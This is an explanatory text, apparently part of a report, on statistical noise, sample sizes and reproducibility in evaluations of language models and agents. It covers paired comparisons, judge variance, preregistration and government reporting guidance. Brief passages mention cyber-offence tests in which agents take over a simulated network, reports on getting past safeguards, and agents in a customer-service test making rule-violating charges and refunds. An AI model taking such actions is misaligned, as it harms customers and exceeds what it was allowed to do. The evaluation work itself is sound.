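pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

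where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Say an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten. Six of those pairs contain only failures and 15 contain only successes, so for this task pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%.

Bjarnason and colleagues give these results for two of their agents:

| Agent | All five succeed (pass^5) | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) |
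|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Pass^5 is the relevant measure for a company that wants an agent to work unattended, because nobody will be there to pick out the successful attempt. Devstral-2 solves only about half the tasks in all five attempts.

The gaps are wide, but would be far wider if every task were equally hard. An agent with a 34.4% chance of solving each task would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. DeepSWE-preview's real figures are much closer together because it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Running each task more times can't remove that difference between tasks.

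### How far repeats narrow a single score

Devstral-2's ten runs in nano-agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. That is enough to work out both kinds of noise:

- The total standard error of one run is √(0.635 × 0.365 / 500), or 2.15 points.
- The run-to-run part is 1.1 points.
- The question-sampling part is √(2.15² − 1.1²), or 1.85 points.
- The standard error of the average of ten runs is √(1.85² + 1.1²/10), or 1.88 points.

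Ten times the computing narrows the 95% margin from 4.2 points to 3.7. An infinite number of runs would get it to 3.6.

Treating ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 separate results is an easy mistake to make. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.68 points, which is less than half the correct figure for a claim about coding tasks in general. For a claim about these 500 tasks only, it is too large, because the correct figure is 1.1/√10, or 0.35 points.

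*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs of each. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

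They also worked out the most that repeating can achieve. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs divide the variance by

1 + run-to-run variance / question-sampling variance

The median was 1.34, which narrows the interval by 14%. Devstral-2's figure was 1.35, and the most variable model's was 1.71, which narrows the interval by 23%. The gain is small because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models. Repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

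### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repeats help much more when the tester wants to know which of two models is better. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so if both answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the models question by question. In symbols, for the results *A* and *B* of two models on a question,

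Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov, is large when the models get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. An unpaired comparison omits it, treating the models as if they had been tested on different sets of questions.

For tests marked right or wrong, the calculation needs only the questions on which the models disagree. If *A* wins on *W*ₐ questions and *B* wins on *W*ᵦ, then

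*z* = (*W*ₐ − *W*ᵦ) / √(*W*ₐ + *W*ᵦ)

and a *z* beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose two agents disagree on 100 of 500 tasks, and one wins 60 of them to the other's 40. The scores are four points apart and *z* is 2.0, which is just significant. An unpaired comparison of two agents that score around 63% would give a *z* of only about 1.3 for the same four points.

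Wang works through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each get about half of them right:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

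Pairing and averaging work best together because each removes a different kind of noise. Pairing requires no extra runs if the tester has kept the result for every question.

The Devstral-2 figures show the same effect. Imagine a second agent with the same run-to-run noise and a similar pattern of strengths, so that question sampling contributes only 0.6 points to the standard error of the difference. (The 0.6 is an assumption, but Wang found that question sampling usually contributes less than half as much as run-to-run noise when comparing models on MATH500.) The standard errors would be:

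| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Difference between agents, unpaired | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| Difference between agents, paired | 1.67 | 0.78 |

Ten runs cut the error of a single score by an eighth and the error of the paired difference by more than half.

Averaging helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, run-to-run noise contributed about six times as much to the standard error of their difference as question sampling did. With one answer per task, *z* was 1.7, and averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

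With enough runs, though, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that they differ. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. The tester should therefore decide how large a difference matters before deciding how many runs to do.

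### How many are enough

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, if the difference is real. The usual target is 80%. To reach it at the 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If *δ* is the smallest difference that matters, *q* and *r* are the question-sampling and run-to-run variances of the paired difference on one question, and *R* is the number of runs, the number of questions needed is about

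*N* ≈ 7.84 × (*q* + *r*/*R*) / *δ*²

For the two agents above, *q* is 0.018 and *r* is 0.121. To detect a difference of three points, the tester could choose any of these designs:

| Runs of each question | Questions needed | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,211 | 1,211 |
| 2 | 684 | 1,368 |
| 3 | 509 | 1,527 |
| 5 | 368 | 1,840 |
| 10 | 263 | 2,630 |

Running many questions once each always takes the fewest attempts. But SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a tester who uses it needs about three runs. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many questions in every row.

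*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this kind of calculation on real data. It took three pairs of small open models whose scores were 6.3 to 10.1 points apart, calculated how many questions would give 80% power, and drew a random sample of that size 1,000 times. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

Good new questions are expensive, which is the main argument for repeats. Zhou and colleagues show that if a question costs *c*ₚ to write and check, and one run of it costs *c*ᵣ, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

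*R* = √( (run-to-run variance / question-sampling variance) × (*c*ₚ / *c*ᵣ) )

If a new task costs as much as ten runs, this gives about two runs for Devstral-2's own score. If a new task costs as much as ten runs of both agents, it gives about eight for the paired comparison.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Those figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply to claims about the same 500 tasks. If question sampling adds 0.6 points to the standard error, as in the example, no number of runs on those tasks will give 80% power to detect a difference smaller than about 1.7 points.

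All these formulas need a fairly large test. Wang uses them above about 100 questions, and Zhou and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues, who advise against them below a few hundred. The formulas also treat questions as independent. If 500 reading questions come in groups of ten about the same passage, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as the simple formula gives. The 500 questions then give about as much precision as 135 independent ones.

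### Adding prompts and judges

Testers can't measure the effect of a choice they made only once, such as the wording of a prompt or the scaffold, by adding more questions and runs. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' two scaffolds and 34.9% in the other.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures several such choices at once. One of his experiments uses AILuminate, a safety test in which AI judges decide whether a model's response is safe. He took 141 responses from four models and had three judges rate each one with five wordings of the instructions, at three temperatures, eight times over. That makes 50,760 calls. Because every combination appears, he could estimate how much each choice contributes to the uncertainty of the average safety score:

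| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Responses in the same hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| The same judge changes its verdict when asked again | under 0.5% |

These shares depend on what the tester is estimating. Messing's supporting information divides up the variance of a single rating instead of the average. Judges' disagreements about particular responses account for 44% of that variance, and differences in their overall strictness account for only about 1%, calculated from his table. Averaging over 141 responses partly cancels the disagreements about particular responses, but it doesn't reduce the effect of strictness, because a strict judge is strict on every response. Strictness therefore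 becomes the largest source of variance in the average.

The results also depend on the statistical scale. When Messing repeated the single-rating analysis with log-odds instead of percentages, the share from judges disagreeing about particular responses rose from 44% to 87%. About 94% of the responses were safe, and near the ends of the range a small change in percentage is a large change in odds. Going from 94% to 97% doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 53% raises them by only 13%. Judge disagreement is large on both scales, but neither figure is a fixed property of AI judges.

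Stronger judges didn't fix the problem. On 24 of the responses, disagreement among three leading commercial models about particular responses made up 61% of the variance in a single rating, compared with 24% for the original, weaker panel.

Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Going on to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

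Using one judge and one wording on a large test can be worse than using them on a small one, because the error bar shrinks while the bias stays. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average over all his judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

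Scaffolds have a similar effect on agents. The published error bars for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they clearly separate four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds. When he also accounted for the choice of tasks and for some models working better with some scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

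### The best of several set-ups

Anyone who tries several set-ups and reports only the best will get an inflated score, even if all of them are equally good. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected inflation from *K* tries is

inflation = *σ* × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)]

where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two tries, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. Devstral-2's ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the best should be about 1.7 points above the average. It was in fact 1.5 above, at 65.0%.

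Messing chose 27 for his own example because Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that 27 private variants of Llama 4 had been on Chatbot Arena before its launch, with only the best result published. He estimates how many Elo points (the site's rating scale) a developer could gain this way by luck alone:

| How the ratings are made | With a median of 163 matches per model | Projected for 3,464 votes per model |
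|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

Collecting more votes removes most of the luck from human ratings but helps little with a single AI judge, because a developer can still pick the variant that happens to score best with that judge. Averaging over several judges and wordings is more effective.

Using separate sets of questions for tuning and evaluation prevents this inflation. If there are no spare questions, the tester should report the average score over all the set-ups, or at least how many were tried.

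### Modelling the difficulty of each question

Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate way of analysing the same data, the generalized linear mixed model. Instead of just averaging the results, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A simple version is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where *p* is the model's chance of getting the question right. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, *p* is 73%; if they are equal, it is 50%. The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers to estimate, and difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, usually with a bell-curve distribution.

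They fitted such models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to ordinary averages but with narrower intervals. These depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Without those assumptions, one can still get a valid interval by averaging the runs of each question and treating each average as one result.

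The method also shows whether to add questions or runs. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results varied less from run to run on the same question but more between questions. So despite the similar averages, the table task benefits more from extra questions and the argument task from extra runs.

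The difficulty estimates can also expose bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a question's difficulty for language models was only weakly related to the level that the question writers had assigned. A question that the strongest models fail and the weakest pass is worth checking for a wrong answer key.

### Why two studies disagree about repeats

Messing found that repeating questions was almost worthless on MMLU. With 200 questions and a fixed number of calls, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot study, which used all the questions before adding new wordings. Asking each question once was just as good until the questions ran out, after which the new wordings cut the error to about half. Wang, by contrast, found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the total noise, and that averaging it out is one of the best things a tester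 can do.

Messing and Wang disagree mostly because Messing was estimating each model's own score, while Wang was estimating the difference between two models. Messing's supporting information gives enough detail to do both calculations on the same MMLU data. For one model's score with one wording, the variance per question is about 0.140, of which 0.028, or 20%, is run-to-run noise. A paired comparison cancels out the difficulty that all the models share, leaving 0.060 from questions that suit one model better than the other and 0.056 from run-to-run noise in the two models. Run-to-run noise therefore makes up nearly half of the variance in the comparison, up from a fifth for a single model's score.

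The kind of task accounts for some of the rest. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while the solutions Wang studied on MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified are long, so chance can affect them more. Temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, which tests predicting what a program does, Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger than question-sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although the total noise hardly changed.

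The four wordings Messing used on MMLU contributed less than 3% of the variance. Many responses to a fifth wording broke off before giving an answer because it lacked an instruction to answer with a letter. Messing excluded that wording, but including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. A tester should read some of the failures before concluding that a test is sensitive to wording.

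### A pilot study

The right numbers of questions, runs, wordings and judges depend on the test, so it is worth measuring the noise in a small trial before paying for the full run.

1. Write down the claim. Is it about these questions or about questions like them? Is it about one model's score or the difference between two? How small a difference matters?
2. Pick at least 30 questions at random. Messing suggests three wordings and five runs of each, or 450 calls. If an AI judge does the grading, include two or three judges. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two kinds of noise.
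3. Save the result of every run on every question. Comparing only the total scores of a few runs is far less accurate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large as with question-level results.
4. Calculate the noise. If *s*ᵢ is the share of *R* runs that got question *i* right, the run-to-run variance is about the average of *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ) × *R*/(*R* − 1). The question-sampling variance is about the variance of *s*ᵢ minus the run-to-run variance divided by *R*.
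5. For a comparison, do the same with the differences between the two models' shares, and subtract the run-to-run variance of both models, each divided by *R*.
6. Put the results into the formula for *N*, and choose the cheapest design that reaches the target. If judges or wordings differ noticeably in their average scores, add more of them before adding runs.
7. Fix the design before starting the main test. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant will eventually produce a "significant" difference between two identical models.

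The subtraction in steps 4 and 5 is needed because questions look more different than they are when each is run only a few times. A question with a true success rate of 50% will often score 0% or 100% over two runs. On MATH500 with five runs, omitting the subtraction gave errors of about 70% in the question-sampling part of a paired comparison, even with 2,000 questions.

Pilot results are rough. Messing compared a $16 pilot with a $75 full study, using two methods of scoring political text. The pilot correctly identified the largest source of noise for both methods. Its prediction of the final variance was within 6% for one method but 26% too low for the other. A tester who can afford it should therefore plan for about a third more questions than the pilot suggests.

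### When each task takes hours

These designs are affordable for short questions. For agents that work for hours, one pass through a test may already use up the budget.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) examined whether language models can improve the software that runs them on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive games. The study followed 27 separate attempts at improvement and evaluated the software at each stage. Evaluating all the versions once cost $16,130, so nine more passes would have added about $145,000. Three extra runs of just the first and last versions would have cost about $28,000.

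The study also calculated how much repeat runs would improve its sensitivity. As it stood, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 6.5 points. If each version's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable improvement only to 5.9 points, because the 27 attempts differed so much from one another. If the standard deviation were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower it to 2.1. Repeating a handful of versions a few times would show which case is closer to the truth, and so whether the rest of the $145,000 is worth spending.

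When money is short, it usually makes sense to run every available task once before repeating any, and then to repeat a random sample to estimate the run-to-run noise. Repeating only the tasks with surprising results biases the score, because the agent gets another chance at tasks it failed by bad luck but not at those it passed by good luck.

Some safety tests have only one task, such as taking over a particular simulated network. If every run succeeds or every run fails, the standard error formula is useless because it gives zero, but an exact calculation is just as easy. If all *n* attempts succeed, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at least 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's network therefore imply a rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Applying the same calculation to the failure rate shows that an agent that fails all five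 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 45%, which is far too high to conclude that it can't carry out the attack. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

Wang suggests that tests with only a few long tasks need to record more than a pass or fail for each task. A tester can record how many stages of an attack the agent completed, or which of a project's requirements it met. Two agents that both fail to take over a network may have reached very different stages, and counting the stages can distinguish the agents with fewer runs. The stages aren't independent, so the tester should still calculate the error from whole attempts and not count each stage as a separate question.

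## Reporting a result so that others can repeat it

A second team can repeat a test only if it knows what the first team did, and most published results include too little detail.

### How often published results can be repeated

For the replication attempts described earlier, Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and only five of those 69 studies (7%) ran. For the rest, nobody could start to check the numbers from the published materials.

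Most of the obstacles were ordinary. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to repair. Eight identified the model only by a general name such as "ChatGPT", and only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 papers whose materials looked complete at first, the most common problems were missing files and software packages with no version number. The only obstacle specific to commercial AI was that OpenAI had retired the model, which happened in at least four cases.

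The five studies that did run show how hard it is to interpret a failed replication. One reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times and got a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. But the paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so they had to guess the version, and they also had to build the software environment themselves. They did not ask the original researchers for help because they wanted an independent replication. The original figure may therefore have been wrong, or correct for a set-up that nobody can now identify.

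In another study, the conclusion changed as well as the numbers. A prompting method had beaten a simpler one at summarising code. With what may have been a newer version of the same model, the method still won for Java but lost for Python and PHP.

A successful replication can also mean little when results vary widely between runs. One paper on finding security flaws reported a precision (the share of alarms that were real) of 75.2% for one set-up. Over 30 repetitions, precision ranged from 50% to 82%. That range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

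Official badges for good research materials don't reliably show that the materials are still usable. About half of the papers with a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) found nine papers with dead links to their materials, and two of the nine had a badge for making their materials available.

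Williams and colleagues also found that, in 177 papers from one of the same conferences, the share that gave the settings for generating text rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Part of that rise may come from a change of models. The most popular model in 2023 was CodeBERT, an older kind that doesn't normally write text and so has no temperature to report.

The gaps are wider on leaderboards and company pages. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each one reported the bare minimum needed to rerun it. For ordinary tests, that minimum was the temperature and the token cap. For agent tests, it also included the harness, the plan and the limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

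Developers' records were less complete than those of outside evaluators. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published a score. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

These figures cover the records that Reuel and colleagues could gather automatically, so a setting mentioned only in a long technical report may count as missing. A blank temperature is also correct for models that don't accept that setting. Neither reason seems likely to explain most of the 96.5%.

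Other parties have rarely checked these results. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for.

### What the guidance asks for, and whom it binds

Government bodies have written guidance on what evaluators should record, but very little of it is compulsory.

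| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | International Network | EU code, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that evaluate language models and agents | Outside evaluators who use existing tests | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main request on repetition | Share the details and data, and qualify the claims | Keep full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings | Get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions |
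| Outside its scope | Evaluations other than automated benchmarks | Interpreting results; special problems of agents | Lighter tests during development |
| Legal force | None | None | Voluntary, but one way to meet legal duties |

NIST published its draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, the news page of NIST's AI centre listed a newer draft, on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, but no final version of AI 800-2. (The centre has changed its name since January, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

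The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guidance partly on the NIST draft, so agreement between the two is not independent support for their advice. The main difference is that NIST devotes a third of its draft to analysing and reporting results, while the International Network concentrates on running the test and keeping records that someone could check later.

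The EU text is Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The chapter's lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. None of the three documents requires a university or start-up to make its published benchmark scores repeatable.

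The chapter lets companies that sign run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated evaluations, during development without following Appendix 3. The appendix applies to the evaluations in the full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. A company can show that these evaluations are reproducible by giving its data, code and methods securely to the EU's AI Office, so a result can count as reproducible even if no member of the public can repeat it.

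### Should a report cover reliability too?

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST's draft concentrates too much on accuracy. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability here means whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids disastrous failures.

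Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Only the first agent's owner can plan ahead and give those tasks to a person. The Princeton researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask for the variation on each task as well as the average. They use five runs per task. NIST's draft instead lists the number of runs as a setting to weigh against cost.

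Repeats matter here because the test measures consistency, which a single run can't show. Five runs give little evidence about any one task, but they are enough to estimate the agent's consistency over a hundred tasks. A tester who can run the test only once can still publish a useful accuracy score, but shouldn't describe the agent as reliable.

The researchers also warn that grading errors distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as failing. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service test, nearly every agent's measured self-knowledge improved.

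### A complete report for an invented test

Everything in this example is invented, including LedgerFix, a test in which an agent finds and corrects errors in a small company's accounts. The last column gives the kind of repetition that becomes impossible or unsafe if the entry is missing.

| Field | Entry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Heron-2, working alone, corrects about 60% of bookkeeping errors like those in LedgerFix | Nobody can test the conclusion with a different set-up |
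| Test | LedgerFix 2.1.0, commit 4e1a9c; 120 evaluation tasks; 30 separate tasks for tuning | A rerun may use different tasks |
| Model | Heron-2 32B, open weights, commit 91c7d0, 16-bit; standard safeguards on, no refusals | A rerun may test another model |
| Serving | Evaluator's own machine; two H100 chips; serving program 1.8.2; batch-invariant mode | No exact replay |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95; seeds 1 to 5, one per run | Without the temperature, no faithful rerun; without the seeds, no exact replay |
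| Prompt | Full text in the repository; best of six on the tuning tasks | No faithful rerun |
| Scaffold | Version 1.4; command line and spreadsheet program | No faithful rerun |
| Effort | High reasoning; 2 million tokens per attempt; one submission | A lower score may only reflect a lower limit |
| Environment | Image digests in the repository; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB at most; four processors; eight containers at once; three-hour timeout; no internet | Failures may come from the machine |
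| Grader | A program, commit c07b52, checks the accounts; an open-weight judge, commit 5fd310, checks the explanation; prompt, rubric and settings in the repository | No regrading by the same standard |
| Human check | Two people graded 100 random attempts and agreed on 97; the grader matched 95 of those | Nobody can correct for the grader's errors |
| Runs | Five per task, 600 attempts, 8–11 June 2026 | Nobody can work out the margin of error |
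| Exclusions | Seven attempts crashed before the first command and had a rerun; nine timeouts counted as failures | A second team may count crashes differently |
| Result | 60.0%; standard error 1.0 point for these tasks, 4.0 for tasks like them; results for every task and run | Nobody can tell whether a new score agrees, or compare task by task |
| Logs | All prompts, responses, commands, finished files and judge responses | No regrading, and little hope of explaining a failed rerun |
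| Plan | Public since 2 June; one later change, a longer timeout after the pilot | Readers can't tell whether the analysis came after the results |
| Cost and interests | $1,800 of computing; Heron's developer paid half | Nobody can budget a rerun or judge the evaluator's independence |
| Access | Tasks and logs available to other evaluators on request | A second team doesn't know whom to ask |

The two standard errors come from a run-to-run variance of 0.06 per task and a question-sampling variance of 0.18:

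√(0.06 / (5 × 120)) = 0.010 and √((0.18 + 0.06/5) / 120) = 0.040

A second team can use the standard errors to judge whether it has reproduced the result. If it runs the same 120 tasks five times each under the same protocol, its score should fall within 1.96 × √2 × 1.0, or about 2.8 points, of the original 95% of the time. If it writes 120 new tasks of the same kind, that range widens to about 11 points. An eight-point gap would therefore be a clear failure to reproduce the result with the same tasks, but unremarkable with new ones. To compare models or calculate more elaborate error bars, such as those in NIST's AI 800-3, readers need only the results for each task and run.

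A tester who uses a commercial model can't fill in every row. Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving a blank, because readers can then distinguish a fact the provider kept secret from one the tester forgot to record.

### Shared harnesses and full logs

The easiest way to fill in such a table is to let software do it during the run. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the company behind Kimi) are harnesses that do this, and they also handle errors and log the results. The International Network recommends such tools because home-made code has more mistakes and is harder for others to reuse. It also recommends keeping the parts of a test separate, so that a second team can, for example, replace the grader without changing anything else.

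Two teams can use the same harness but run a test differently, so the report must give the harness's name and version and the test's settings. Teams that use the same harness will also share its bugs. Their scores may agree because both are wrong in the same way, and only a team with different software is likely to notice.

The International Network says that average scores are "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of what happened in the environment. If an AI judge did the grading, evaluators should keep its logs too. They should label each log as coming from debugging, tuning or the final test, so that no one later mistakes an early trial with a broken prompt for the published result.

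Logs are most valuable when the model is no longer available, because a second team can still search them for cheating or count how many responses broke off early. The Princeton researchers used logs to check whether agents had obeyed rules during the task. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer service test, which the final scores would not have shown.

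### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means fixing the aims and methods of a study before collecting the data. The International Network's version requires evaluators to write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. The draft leaves gaps for the numbers, but writing it forces evaluators to decide which score will be the headline, how to merge repeated runs and how to handle crashes. These decisions can change the result. Switching between Sarkar's two equally defensible merging rules moved a headline figure by seven points.

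No record in *Evaluation Cards* had a link to a preregistered plan. This may be partly because the field for such a link is new, but it suggests that the practice is rare.

Preregistration is hard to apply to elicitation, because nobody knows the best prompt before trying several. A tester can instead preregister the procedure for finding one, including the tuning tasks, the number of prompts to try, the spending limit and the rule for choosing the winner. Changes are acceptable if the report lists them. For example, the LedgerFix evaluators lengthened the timeout after their pilot, and a reader who knows this can ask whether the change favoured the model.

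### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results, with software that converts files from Inspect and other harnesses into that format. It can hold overall scores and the result for each question. *Evaluation Cards* combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and shows which details are missing.

A repeatable report identifies the exact test and source behind each score. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" traces back to an accuracy figure from Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, a smaller test in the same family. A team that got a different number on the original MATH problems would have run the wrong test.

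A reporting format can only include details that someone recorded. Reuel and colleagues' minimum criteria for rerunning a test also leave out seeds and hardware, so a record that meets them may still lack the details needed to repeat the run exactly.

### Open questions or private ones

Publishing a test's questions lets anyone look for mistakes in them. The Terminal-Bench audit, for instance, followed reports from users, who could see the tasks. Similar faults in a private test would probably go uncorrected for longer.

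Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Their scores can be repeatable and still overstate how well they handle new questions.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for the International Network, proposes publishing part of a test and keeping the rest private. The private part then serves as a check. Suppose a model gets 85% of 300 public questions right but only 70% of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about five points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester split the questions at random, leakage is the most likely explanation.

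Keeping a small share of a test's questions private protects only those questions, because developers can use the public ones to generate thousands of similar questions for training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion would reduce this risk substantially, but evaluators haven't settled how large that proportion should be.

NIST has gone further and keeps all the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data they have never seen. The programme started with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Outside researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models do on them.

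Only NIST can repeat such a test, so readers have to trust its questions and grading, although the researchers who supply the data can vouch for their own part. Using identical data each time makes NIST's comparisons between models much more reliable. NIST warns that results from the few early datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

Evaluators can make a private test easier to trust without publishing it. They can let a second evaluator inspect the questions in confidence, and release questions when they retire them. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, so that anyone later given the file can check that it hasn't changed.

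### Dangerous content

Some material has to stay private however well the evaluators guard against leakage. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards is a manual for doing it again. ISED suggests three levels of detail:

- The public gets an account of how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples.
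- Governments and other trusted evaluators can see more, under controls.
- The developer gets the detailed findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix.

For such tests, a second trusted team should repeat the work and publish whether it got the same result. The public can't check either team's work, but two independent teams are less likely to make the same mistake than one team is to make it alone.

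### Access and cost

Before a model's release, outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer gives them access. The EU chapter asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developers search properly and find nobody qualified. The evaluators should get enough computing power to repeat their runs and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the chapter describes at least 20 business days as enough time. Developers also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the questions private.

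If evaluators test a model before its release, the developer may still change it before the public gets access. The report should identify the exact version tested, and the evaluators should repeat a sample of the test on the released version.

Cost limits replication even when access is easy. Angermeir and colleagues capped spending at $500 per study, so they stopped after 15 repetitions of part of the translation study, at about $30 each. Researchers who answered a questionnaire from Williams and colleagues had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in a year, and 56% didn't know whether they could sustain that spending.

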